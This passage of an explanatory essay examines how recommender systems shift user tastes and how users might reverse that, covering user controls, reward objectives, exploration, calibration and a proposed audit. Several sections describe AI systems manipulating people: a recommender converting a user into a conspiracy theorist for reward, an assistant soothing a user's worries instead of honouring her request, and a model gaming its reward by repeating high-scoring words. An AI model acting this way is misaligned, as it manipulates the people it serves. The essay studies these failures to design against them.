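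The sliders gave people more influence. On average, people who started with fairly or very extreme news used it to move towards the centre, while those who started with the most moderate news moved slightly away from it. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may look for a preferred level of extremeness.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because each third contained only about 34 people, split between the two groups. In each third, the difference between the groups is significant at the usual 5% level but does not meet the paper's stricter threshold, which allows for multiple tests. For all participants together, the difference is not significant, so the rise of 0.15 could be due to chance.

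Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that moving to the centre reduced political diversity. They scored diversity from 0, when every article has the same rating, to 1, when all five ratings are equally common. Diversity fell by 0.17 in the slider group, but it also fell by 0.16 among people who could only vote, so the sliders were probably not the cause. A feed can easily become both more moderate and less diverse. A feed spread evenly over the five ratings has a diversity of 1 and an extremeness of 1.2, while a feed of only centrist articles scores 0 on both.

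After the session, the slider group and the voting-only group agreed to a similar extent that they had seen politically diverse articles, so using the sliders had not made people more critical of their feeds. When the researchers then showed the voting-only group a chart of the political positions of the articles they had seen, far fewer of them still thought the selection had been diverse. A simple chart may therefore be enough to make people aware of a narrow feed, but they also need a control to change it. People with sliders felt they had learned more about how news recommenders work, but enjoyed using the system less.

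### Whether people would use these controls

Social Media Today wrote of Instagram's tool, "People won't use it, of course", and argued that Meta is counting on this because behaviour-based recommendations keep people on its apps longer. When the tool became available to all English-speaking users of Reels, the publication wrote that it would give them "at least the illusion" of influence. These are a commentator's opinions, and neither the articles nor Meta's announcements give usage figures. No public figures seem to exist for "Your Algorithm" or "Dear Algo".

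There is better evidence on older controls. According to Carroll and colleagues, a 2025 review of industry experience by Cunningham and colleagues found that people rarely use controls such as "See less often" buttons. This is consistent with the video platform described earlier, where most users reported fewer than one in 1,000 of the videos they saw.

How often people use feedback buttons is a poor guide to written requests, however. Ruth might have to reject dozens of crime series to change her feed, whereas one sentence could do the same if the app gave it enough weight and kept applying it. Even someone who wrote only two requests a year might benefit. But writing a sentence takes more thought than clicking a button, and people may not know what to ask for.

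Convenience also matters. In Mozilla's YouTube experiment, a one-click button roughly doubled the rate at which most volunteers gave feedback. Instagram began testing easier access to its tool in June 2026. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Instagram запускає функції Reels, які ніхто не просив*, people in the tests can open it by swiping down in the main feed or up in Reels, or use buttons under a reel to say whether they want similar videos. The most popular reply to the announcement was a request for Instagram to show only posts from accounts people follow. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, writes that the tests don't address some of users' biggest requests.

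Survey answers don't establish how many people would use such tools. In the United States, 46% of people prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users, however, 38% prefer chronological feeds and 44% prefer algorithmic ones. These users see the most recommendations, so they might gain the most from correcting an algorithmic feed, but the survey didn't measure whether they use the controls they already have.

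The experiments can't answer this question, because the researchers made sure that participants used the controls. The news recommender took participants to the sliders automatically, and the Letterboxd users received a $20 gift card for taking part in a session for finding films. Meta could answer it by publishing how many people have changed their topics and how different their feeds were a month later.

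## Which taste should a correction restore?

Feedback buttons, resets and written requests are all meant to give people what they want at the time they use them. That seems right for Ruth, who is now tired of crime and wants documentaries. But in the spring she was happily watching almost nothing but crime, and she would have requested more of it. Someone has to decide which of her tastes counts before judging whether the app has wronged her or what a correction should restore.

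### Four candidates

One option is to restore Ruth's taste from before the shift. She had no strong preferences when she joined, so the app would show her a little of everything. It would also treat her new liking for documentaries as a fault, since she didn't have that last winter either. Carroll and colleagues, who used initial taste as a baseline in the simulation described earlier, called this proposal "very crude". Applied strictly, it would hold people to the tastes they had when they signed up.

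Going by her present taste avoids that problem and gives her the documentaries she wants today. But in the spring it would have meant a feed full of crime. If the app had spent the winter deliberately building up her appetite for crime, her enjoyment would count as proof that it had served her well.

Another candidate is the taste Ruth would have now if the app had never recommended anything. Nobody can observe it, because she did use the app. Carroll and colleagues would ideally have used the taste of someone who could see and take in all the available content, but no such person exists, so they settled for the random feed described earlier. Even a perfect estimate might not deserve much weight, because without the app Ruth could still have picked up her taste for crime stories from a colleague who lent her novels.

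The remaining option is the taste Ruth endorses on reflection. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that we can't tell welcome changes of taste from unwelcome ones without knowing a person's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own likes and dislikes. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure. If crime is Ruth's guilty pleasure, her clicks are a poor guide to the taste she endorses.

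The app would have to ask her, and the wording of the question matters. Ruth might be slightly ashamed of enjoying crime and still not want to lose the enjoyment, so asking whether she likes being a crime fan is different from asking whether she wants to be one next year. Her answer may also be a product of the winter. Ashton and Franklin describe meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences, but they accept that a recommender could change those too, and that the person's approval could then be used to justify everything that followed.

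### When the reward function changes too

Reinforcement learning normally uses one fixed reward function to score everything that happens. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each taste $\theta$ that the person could have. (Their $\theta$ also covers moods and beliefs.) The system's action $a_t$ can then change both the situation $s_t$ and the person's taste, with probabilities given by

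$$\mathcal T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

Each recommendation now has several scores, because different tastes rate it differently, and the designer has to choose which scores to add up. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over $H$ steps roughly maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

in which the user's taste at each moment scores what the system does at that moment. Replacing $\theta_t$ with $\theta_0$ would let the starting taste score everything, and replacing it with $\theta_H$ would give that role to the final taste. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

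| Objective | Taste that does the scoring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The taste at each moment | Changing the taste can pay |
| Final reward | The taste at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The taste at the start | Can lock the person in |
| Natural shifts reward | The taste the person would have had without the system | No credit for helping them develop a better one |
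| Constrained real-time reward | The taste at each moment, but the system may not alter how it develops | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The taste at each moment, looking one step ahead | Still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One taste chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every taste the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

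In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. With his natural taste, Bob scores conspiracy content at −100 and being left alone at 10. A single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the content at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural taste.

Over three steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 in real-time reward, while leaving him alone earns 30. A system that maximises real-time reward therefore converts him. One that maximises final reward does so even if it has only one step, because the converted Bob scores that step at 100. One that maximises initial reward does not convert him if he starts with his natural taste. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he likes, it keeps him that way and converts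 him again whenever he recovers.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for a person who has two possible tastes and can't return to the first, any lasting gain in average real-time reward makes the shift worthwhile over a long enough period, as the earlier click calculations suggested. But a system with a short horizon can miss the damage from clickbait, which gets a click today and reduces the user's trust later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

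A second example shows why no general formula can determine which taste to restore. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised, she is glad of it and wants more. Carroll and colleagues give this example the same numbers as Bob's. Anyone who thinks the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana is relying on something outside the mathematics, such as a view about which taste is better or how the change came about. The same would apply to anyone who approved of an app that drew a contented crime fan into documentaries but objected to one that drew a contented documentary fan into crime.

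ParetoUD, one of the paper's proposals, is meant to avoid choosing between a person's possible tastes. It accepts a system only if the outcome is at least as good as having no system, judged by every taste the person could have. Among the systems that pass this test, it selects one that can't be improved by the standard of one taste without becoming worse by the standard of another. In Bob's case, the only option that passes is to leave him alone.

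Ruth would get a little more from it. Suppose that without recommendations, her app would show equal amounts of crime and documentaries. At the click rates used earlier, that feed scores 0.40 under her spring taste (60% for crime and 20% for documentaries) and 0.45 under her present taste (30% and 60%). A feed of nature documentaries fails because it scores only 0.20 under her spring taste. A feed of true-crime documentaries would pass if it scored 0.50 under both tastes, and nature documentaries could then replace up to a third of it. At least two-thirds of the feed would still be true crime, even though Ruth had asked to get away from crime.

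These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would on a real platform. They also assume that the system knows the person's tastes perfectly, so better measurement wouldn't remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort that people help one another acceptably without a theory of which of a person's wishes count when they change.

Ruth's complaint is also easier to resolve than Bob's. A feed of mostly crime suits only the taste she had in the spring, not her open-minded taste of last winter or her present one, and she doesn't endorse it on reflection. The choice between standards matters more for judging what the app did to her over the winter than for deciding whether it should stop showing her mostly crime now.

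However, Ruth may just have had enough crime for now. Carroll and colleagues doubt that being full should count as a change in what someone wants, since a person who has just eaten breakfast will want it again tomorrow. If Ruth's boredom is like that, the app should show her less crime for a while but not treat it as a genre she dislikes.

### Asking for documentaries and watching crime

Ruth might ask for documentaries and then watch four crime episodes in a row. A system that infers taste from behaviour would discount her request. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who refills a guest's empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

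Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. The considered self gets an average value of $\bar v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability $q$ that it wants another. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive self has a probability $p$ of starting the next item before the considered self can decide. Kleinberg and colleagues call this probability "moreishness". For a user who opens the app, the expected net benefit and the expected number of items watched are

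$$\text{benefit}=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{items}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose $\bar v$ is 2, $W$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.75 for both of Ruth's genres, so that she wants four episodes on average. The genres differ only in moreishness, because crime episodes end on cliffhangers. (These numbers are invented.)

| Feed | Moreishness | Episodes watched | Net benefit to Ruth |
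|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 0.20 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Half and half | 0.475 | 4.90 | 3.10 |
| Crime | 0.75 | 7.00 | 1.00 |

The app records how many episodes Ruth watches but not how much she benefits from them. Crime gets 65% more viewing, which could equally mean that she values crime more. If moreishness rose to 0.8, she would watch eight episodes and gain nothing overall, and beyond that point she would be better off cancelling. The company would see engagement rise to its highest level and then drop to zero.

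In this model, Ruth's request and her viewing are compatible, because the request shows what she values and the viewing partly shows what she finds hard to stop. The model also suggests that she doesn't need a ban on crime shows. When episodes autoplay, a half-and-half feed keeps most of the benefit of documentaries, because fewer cliffhangers lead straight into another episode.

Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to a user who chooses from several items, any of which may tempt the impulsive self. If ten crime titles each independently have a 20% chance of tempting Ruth, at least one will tempt her 89% of the time. Replacing five of them with documentaries that never tempt her would lower that figure only to 67%. A correction that halves the number of crime titles on her screen could therefore still leave her watching a lot of crime.

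A company needs evidence beyond viewing time to tell the two explanations apart. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people after a session whether they were happy with it, or checking whether they leave as soon as a reminder to take a break interrupts them. Another warning sign is that sessions grow longer while fewer people choose to visit.

The model assumes that the considered self should take priority, so it can't show that Ruth's request deserves it. She may have asked for documentaries because she thinks she ought to like them, and then found them dull. Gripping television also isn't always bad for her. If the value of an episode rose steadily from 2 to 3 as moreishness went from 0 to 1, she would benefit most at a moreishness of 0.5. The model also treats users as unchanging, so it can't represent how a winter of crime series might have made her more impulsive about crime.

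### Tastes people are glad to have acquired

People come to like many things through exposure, and sometimes they want to. One of the two researchers who wrote the meta-preferences paper dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing good food. A recommender designed never to influence taste would not help someone like him. Ashton and Franklin warn that preventing such changes can trap people in tastes they don't want. Carroll and colleagues add that for some systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots, changing the user may be the main purpose.

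*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) criticises definitions that count any significant change in preference as manipulation. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible change from manipulation, and both from preference change in general. It is difficult to decide which changes are permissible and which are manipulation.

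Ashton and Franklin look at how the change comes about. People generally approve of changing through knowledge and experience they have sought out. Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as a deliberate change that an outside party makes without the person's permission and that reduces their autonomy. They don't require it to be secret, so an app could manipulate Ruth even if she knew exactly how it worked.

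By this account, Ruth's winter is a borderline case. The app put a crime series at the top of her screen, and she chose to watch it and then another. If the app was myopic, it had no incentive to change her taste, and "deliberate" seems the wrong word. If it was a long-horizon system that had learned to build up a crime habit to increase later viewing, the charge is much stronger. But user tampering, as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, can also broaden a taste, so the question depends on what Ruth would have agreed to as well as on the app's incentive.

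### Consent beforehand and approval afterwards

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender which can predict how an item will change someone's preferences should ask permission before showing it. They compare this to film classifications, which warn viewers about a film's content so they can avoid reactions they don't want. Asking permission would be hard in Ruth's case. No single episode turned her into a crime fan, so there was no obvious moment to ask, and if a warning appeared before every episode, she would soon click it away out of habit.

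She might not have known how to answer, either. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't know what some experiences will be like until they have them, and that those experiences also change what people care about. Someone deciding whether to have such an experience can't rely on imagining how much they will enjoy the result. Crime series rarely change anyone that deeply, and Ruth could try an episode first. But she would learn only whether she liked that episode, not how she would feel about watching little else by spring.

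A person who approves of a new taste afterwards knows what it is like, but the change itself may have produced the approval. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant aims to maximise her later satisfaction and has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

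Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people whose values change should give some weight to their past, present and future values when they decide. If Ruth's spring taste and her present taste count equally, crime scores 0.45 and documentaries 0.40, so the app should keep showing her crime. Documentaries score higher only if her present taste gets more than about 57% of the weight. Whoever sets the weights would also have to decide whether a taste should count for less if the app created it to increase viewing.

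Asking people in advance what they want doesn't remove such judgements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* considers having Meta ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and take their answers into account. A platform that earns money from users' time has a conflict of interest in following their answers, and some wishes may be wrong to follow.

Ruth could still give more limited consent. She can't approve a taste she doesn't yet have, but she can agree to try unfamiliar genres on the condition that she can leave them when she wants. On those terms, she might have no complaint about the winter, when she chose each series and enjoyed it. The condition was no longer met later, when she had had enough of crime series and the app kept recommending them.

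## How can a recommender be built so that users can change course?

Whether Ruth can leave a genre she is tired of depends largely on how engineers built the app's recommender. It may have too little evidence about documentaries or too much old evidence about crime. It may fill every screen with her strongest interest, or receive more reward when her tastes stay the same. Each of these faults needs a different fix, and fixing one can make another worse.

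### Finding out what else she likes

A recommender can gather the missing evidence through exploration. Companies usually expect exploration to make recommendations worse in the short term but improve them later by providing better data. In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) argued that exploration can also please users directly by helping them discover new interests. The researchers, all at Google, tested this by modifying the REINFORCE recommender described earlier.

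One modification rewarded the policy for spreading its probabilities more evenly over the catalogue. In offline tests of a fairly strong version, the chance that two recommended items came from different topics rose from 78% to 86%, but an accuracy score fell from 0.070 to 0.053. In live tests, neither of two strengths significantly improved the company's measure of user enjoyment, and the stronger one did slightly worse.

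Another modification paid extra for discoveries:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} c\,R^e_t & \text{if the item reveals a new interest} \\ R^e_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R^e_t$ is the usual discounted reward from that item onwards, and $c$ was 4 in the live test. An item counted as a discovery only if the user responded well to it and had not engaged with its topic in the past week. Offline, this version's recommendations were as varied as the previous version's and lost less accuracy, scoring 0.063. In a six-week live test, it significantly improved enjoyment. People also engaged with more topics than the control group, and the gap widened during the test. Variety seems to have helped only when it included items people liked.

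In the earlier example, Ruth's app estimated her interest at 0.60 for crime and 0.20 for documentaries. Multiplying the documentary estimate by 4 gives 0.80, so the app would try a documentary at once. But if she clicked on it, documentaries would stop counting as new for a week. The estimate would then be 3/11, or about 0.27, so the app would return to crime.

Chen and colleagues also marked each past discovery in the user's history, which helps with this problem. With these marks, the network learned to update a user's vector less after familiar items, while its response to discoveries hardly changed, so discoveries had more relative influence. In a live test, adding the marks led more occasional visitors to become regular ones.

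The one-week window has a drawback for someone who wants to leave a genre. After Ruth had watched only documentaries for a week, a crime series would count as a discovery and earn the extra reward if she responded well to it. A one-year window would avoid this and performed about as well in the offline tests.

Exploration can also mean testing new items to find out whether anyone likes them. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that ordinary live tests of this kind of exploration often show no effect on engagement or even a loss. They argue that the benefit comes later, as more items find an audience, and they link this growth to a better long-term experience for users. Ruth would gain from a wider choice of documentaries only if the app also learned to show them to her.

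The app learns more from exploration when the items differ. Dean and colleagues prove this for a simple recommender that shows one item at a time. If every item could be recommended to someone, a user can reach all of them when she is free to choose her ratings for enough sufficiently different items. One item for each number in her vector is enough, which means 16 ratings for the smallest model they tested and 512 for the largest. Sixteen crime series would probably be too alike to have this effect.

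### Asking a language model for ideas

A recommender that learns to explore from past behaviour mostly learns the changes of interest that users have already made. *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024) says that earlier exploration models were still subject to the feedback loop for this reason. If hardly anyone moves from crime to nature documentaries because the app never suggests it, the logs will contain few examples of that move. A language model has been trained on text about both subjects from outside the logs, so it can suggest the move.

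*User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, which Google has deployed on a short-video platform with billions of users. One language model takes two topics from a person's recent viewing and proposes new ones, producing five times as many as the system needs. A second model, trained on how people with similar histories responded to earlier suggestions, picks the best. An ordinary recommender then chooses videos within those topics.

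Adding the second model increased the share of recommended videos that people played and finished, and the number of topics they engaged with. It slightly reduced the share of recommendations on topics new to the user, but that share was still the highest of any model in the comparison.

The researchers had first tried to train the proposing model directly with reinforcement learning, using predicted user responses as the reward. The model learned to repeat words that scored well, such as "cat" and "toys", and the share of its answers in the correct format fell from over 99% to 2%. Using the second model only to choose among suggestions avoided this collapse.

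A more recent system writes a description of each user's interests and adds new ideas related to them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, tested it for over 30 days on a Google video platform. Watch time and the number of topics people engaged with each rose by 0.04%. Both gains were statistically significant but tiny for any one person. If people engaged with 50 topics on average, 0.04% would mean one extra topic for every 50 people.

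For each request, the system picked one existing interest and one new idea at random and retrieved videos for both. Videos retrieved for new ideas appeared on people's screens 41% less often than the others, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. The researchers infer that the ranking models are poor at surfacing unfamiliar content. The ranking models may also have let through only the most promising of the unfamiliar videos, which would make them look better than the average suggestion. Either way, ranking can filter out much of the unfamiliar content that the system retrieves.

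Both systems start from what a person has already watched, so after a winter of watching crime, Ruth might get suggestions about forensic science or famous trials. The 2026 system also revives dormant interests, because the platform's usual recommender has what the researchers call a "severe recency bias". By autumn, crime might be one of Ruth's dormant interests. In the researchers' surveys, outdated interests were among the main reasons people were dissatisfied with the descriptions.

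Recommenders can also lack evidence about what people dislike. Ivanova and colleagues, whose tests showed that a model can treat disliked films like liked ones, propose training separate networks on liked and disliked items. On one million film ratings, this method's top ten included the next film 17.2% of the time when the user liked it and 9.9% when they didn't, compared with 15.9% and 8.6% for training only on liked films. On a set of reviews of toys, however, the method found fewer liked items than a model trained on everything. It also predicts from a person's liked items alone, so if Ruth rejected a crime series tonight, her recommendations would reflect that only after the company retrained the model.

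### Forgetting at the right speed

Stale evidence calls for forgetting. A simple method gives less weight to an item the further back it lies in a person's history. With a half-life of $h$ items, an item watched $k$ items ago has the weight

$$w_k = 2^{-k/h}$$

Suppose Ruth's profile is the weighted share of crime in what she has watched, and it stands at 90% when she switches entirely to documentaries. The middle column of the table shows how many documentaries she must watch before crime falls to 10% of the profile. The last column shows how far the crime share would rise from zero if she later watched four crime episodes with a visiting friend. (The half-lives are invented.)

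| Half-life | Documentaries until crime falls to 10% | Crime share after four episodes with a friend |
|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 32 | 24% |
| 50 items | 158 | 5% |
| 200 items | 634 | 1% |

A short half-life lets Ruth change course quickly, but a single evening can then distort her feed. A long half-life protects her feed from that distortion but slows the change. No single setting avoids both problems, because four crime episodes look the same in the record whether her taste is changing or a friend picked them.

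Many systems therefore keep recent and older behaviour apart. Kuaishou's OneRec, for example, takes in the last 20 interactions separately from a much longer history. If Ruth's app averaged a profile with a half-life of 10 items and one with a half-life of 200, the crime share would fall from 90% to about 45% after 32 documentaries. In the separate case of the evening with the friend, the share would rise to only 13%. But going from 90% to 10% would take more than 430 documentaries, because the profile with the longer half-life would still contain so much crime.

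Hosseinmardi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested YouTube with bots. The bots' homepages adjusted quickly on average but kept a few of the old videos for much longer, though this doesn't establish that YouTube combines two profiles. A platform could clear old recommendations sooner by reducing the old topic's weight in the long-term profile when a user deliberately asks for a change, while leaving the rest of that profile alone.

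### Calibration and its target

A recommender can have a balanced profile of a user and still produce a narrow list. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. If the system knows nothing else, recommending only romances is right 70% of the time, while recommending the two genres in proportion is right 58% of the time. A system trained for accuracy therefore tends to crowd out the smaller interest. Knowing which films are popular doesn't necessarily help. Using a large set of film ratings, Steck estimates that this person would still be slightly more likely to watch the tenth most popular romance than the most popular action film.

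Calibration gives each interest a share of the list that matches its share of the person's history. Let $p(g\mid u)$ be genre $g$'s share of what user $u$ has watched and $q(g\mid u)$ its share of the recommended list. Steck, who worked at Netflix, measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$C_{\text{KL}} = \sum_g p(g\mid u)\log\frac{p(g\mid u)}{\tilde q(g\mid u)}, \qquad \tilde q = 0.99\,q + 0.01\,p$$

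The small adjustment to $q$ keeps the measure finite when a genre is missing from the list. The system then chooses the list $I$ that maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,s(I) - \lambda\,C_{\text{KL}}$$

where $s(I)$ is the sum of the recommender's usual scores and $\lambda$ sets how much calibration counts. In practice, it builds the list one title at a time, each time adding the title that raises this total most. No retraining is necessary, because calibration happens after the recommender has scored the titles. The cost is lower accuracy in predicting what people watch.

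For Ruth, the result depends on the target. If 90% of her history is crime and the rest is documentaries, lists of ten titles have these mismatches:

| List | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| 10 crime | 0.37 |
| 9 crime, 1 documentary | 0 |
| 5 crime, 5 documentaries | 0.36 |
| 1 crime, 9 documentaries | 1.69 |

An evenly split list is penalised about as much as one that is all crime, and the list Ruth would like best is penalised most. The single documentary helps, because it keeps giving the app some evidence about her interest in documentaries. But suppose her history holds 90 crime plays and 10 documentary plays, and the app always matches its recommendations to the running totals. If she clicks on 30% of crime items and 60% of documentaries, documentaries would fill half her feed only after about 3,700 recommendations in total.

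A platform that uses calibration therefore has to decide which part of a user's history, if any, to base the target on. Steck's formula can give recent films more weight. Lin and colleagues (2024) illustrate why that matters with a reader who spent seven years on spy thrillers, then turned to historical novels and, in the last two years, to science fiction. Recommendations from all three genres would match her full history but might not reflect what she wants now.

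Steck also acknowledges that calibration alone doesn't help people escape a filter bubble, a feed that keeps repeating their established interests. He proposes mixing a neutral distribution $p_0$ into the target:

$$\bar p(g\mid u) = \beta\,p_0(g) + (1-\beta)\,p(g\mid u)$$

If $p_0$ gives crime and documentaries half each and $\beta$ is 0.5, Ruth's target for crime falls from 90% to 70%. With only two genres, no value of $\beta$ can bring it below 50%.

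Spotify has tested a version of calibration that learns the target mix of content. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method adjusts the balance of music, podcasts and audiobooks on the app's home page to the user and to circumstances such as time of day and device. In live tests, it produced higher engagement than calibration based on historical averages, particularly with podcasts, which are rare in a history made up mostly of music. The method chooses among types of content, not genres. It also learns the mix from what people engage with, so it might not follow a request that conflicted with their behaviour.

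Ruth could also set the target herself. If she asked for 20% crime, a calibrated list of ten would contain about two crime titles, as long as retrieval had supplied enough documentaries. She could then easily predict and check the effect of her request, whereas the effect of the kind of written request described earlier depends on a weight that platforms don't publish.

### When the trouble is boredom

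Ruth may still like crime and simply have seen too much of it. *CIRS* (2022) presents a recommender for this case, trained by interacting with simulated users. It uses a causal model to account for overexposure, the loss of satisfaction that comes from seeing similar things too often. In a simple version of the idea, satisfaction is

$$r = \frac{y}{1+e}$$

where $y$ is the person's underlying interest and $e$ is the effect of recent exposure, which fades during a break. If Ruth's interest in crime is still 0.6 and $e$ has reached 1, she will click on 30% of crime items, exactly as she does now. A lasting change of taste to 0.3, with no overexposure, would produce the same clicks.

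The two explanations differ only in what happens after a break. If Ruth was bored, her click rate on crime would climb back towards 60%. If her taste has changed, it would stay near 30%. A recommender designed for boredom will stop showing her crime for a while and then bring it back, which is right if she was bored but causes the relapse she wants to avoid if her taste has changed. Offering her one crime series after a month and waiting for her response would be a reasonable test, provided the app doesn't fill her screen with more crime series as soon as she watches it.

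The evidence for *CIRS* comes from simulations, to which its developers added a rule that users quit when bored. A method that avoids boring users should do well under that rule. How much it would help on a real platform depends on how quickly people tire of a genre and regain interest in it.

### Commands that set the old profile aside

*User-controllable Recommendation Against Filter Bubbles* (Wang, Feng et al., 2022) proposes a recommender that warns people when their feed has become narrow and lets them correct it with a command. They can ask for more of a category, such as action films, or more of what another age group likes. They can also ask for less of the category that dominates their history, or less of what is typical of their own group. Ruth could ask for less of her dominant category even if she didn't yet know what she wanted instead.

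A profile learned from old behaviour keeps pulling recommendations back towards the user's old tastes. Retraining the model after every request would be too slow and expensive. The system instead calculates what it would recommend without the out-of-date part of the profile, treats the difference from its actual recommendations as that part's influence, and subtracts it. A ranking rule then applies the user's request for a category, with adjustable strength.

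Suppose the app scores crime at 0.60 and documentaries at 0.20 for Ruth, but would score them at 0.50 and 0.30 without what it learned from her winter viewing. Removing the winter's influence still leaves crime ahead by 0.20, so the command also has to raise documentaries by more than 0.20 to rank them first. This works like a reset that the app can undo, because it hasn't deleted anything. But while the command applied, the app would also ignore the useful parts of her winter profile.

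Wang and colleagues tested the method on existing data about films, books and videos. They report that it recommended more of what users were assumed to want, without sacrificing accuracy. Nobody gave a real command in these tests, so the results can't show whether people would understand the warnings or be happy with the feed a week later.

### Removing the reward for changing her

None of these repairs removes the incentive a long-horizon system can have to shift people's tastes. Exploration could even help such a system identify the most profitable tastes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose a more direct solution in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). Designers mark some part of the world, here the user's taste, as "delicate" and train the system only on reward that doesn't come from influencing that part.

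For a recommender, this could mean scoring every recommendation by the taste the user would have had under some harmless baseline policy:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\,R(s_t,a_t;\bar\theta_t)$$

Here $\bar\theta_t$ is that hypothetical taste at step $t$. In an earlier example, the app gained by showing Ruth ten crime items she mostly ignored, because her renewed taste for crime then brought in 0.6 clicks per item instead of 0.5. Under this objective, a crime item would still score 0.3 however much she came to like crime, so the app would gain nothing by steering her back to it, at any discount factor. The penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested only lowers the return from such a shift, so a large enough gain in engagement could still outweigh it.

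This kind of training also removes the reward for welcome changes. If Ruth were still a crime fan, the system would get no reward for broadening her taste, because it would keep scoring documentaries by her old one. It might show her some to find out whether she already liked them, but not to help her acquire the taste. Someone would also have to choose the baseline, which again raises the question of which taste the system should follow.

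The causal model is even harder to obtain. The company has to estimate how Ruth would have responded to an item if her taste had developed differently, but it never observes her taste, only her clicks on the feed she actually had. If she clicks more on crime in March than in January, the cause could be the app, a colleague's recommendation or a better season of television. Experiments with randomised feeds could separate these causes on average, but they would have to last for months and measure more than clicks. A wrong model could leave part of the incentive in place without anyone noticing.

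Removing the incentive also wouldn't prevent accidental changes like those the myopic recommenders caused in the earlier simulations. There seems to be no published test of path-specific objectives on a live recommender.

### A proposed recovery test

The live tests described here mostly measured engagement or variety, so they don't establish whether users who want to change course can do so. A platform or outside auditor could test this directly using the procedure below, which is a proposal, not an established standard.

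The testers would have each scripted account watch 100 items on one topic, then give every account the same new taste, such as a 30% chance of playing an item on the old topic and a 60% chance of playing one on a new topic. They would use probabilities because an account that played everything in its script would make the change too easy to detect. One group would request the change with the platform's own control, and another would only change what it plays. A third group of new accounts would have the new taste but no history with the old topic, to show what a normal feed looks like for that taste.

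The testers would report four results together:

| Measure | How to obtain it | How a poor system could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations until recovery | Count until the old topic's share matches the new accounts' share and stays there for another 100 recommendations | By forgetting everything |
| Old topic's share after one accidental watch | Play one item on the topic to the end, then measure the next 100 recommendations | By ignoring real changes of taste |
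| Share of the catalogue reachable | Choose titles at random beforehand and count how many the accounts can bring into their feeds | By showing unsuitable titles at random |
| Satisfaction weeks later | Survey real users who asked for a change | By making the feed pleasant without making the change |

To simulate the accidental watch, half of the recovered accounts and some of the new accounts would play the item, and the rest would not. Comparing the new accounts with the recovered ones would show whether the profile had kept any trace of the old interest, which the TikTok experiment could not show. With 20 accounts in each group, a rise from 5% to 8% of the feed would be distinguishable from chance, as long as accounts in the same group received similar feeds.

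A platform could calculate the reachable share of titles from its own model. An auditor can only try different behaviour and see which titles appear, but Dean and colleagues note that this sampling still gives a lower bound on that share. The true share may be higher because a title that never appeared might have appeared after a different series of clicks.

Scripted accounts can't be satisfied or disappointed, so the last measure needs people. When users ask for a change, the platform would randomly offer some of them a new version of the control and the rest the existing one. Four and eight weeks later, it would ask both groups whether they were getting too much of the old topic and whether they were glad they had made the change. Some people in Ruth's position will have gone back to crime content by then. The survey should ask whether they wanted to, because a feed full of crime content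 would be a correct response for those who did and a failure for those who didn't.
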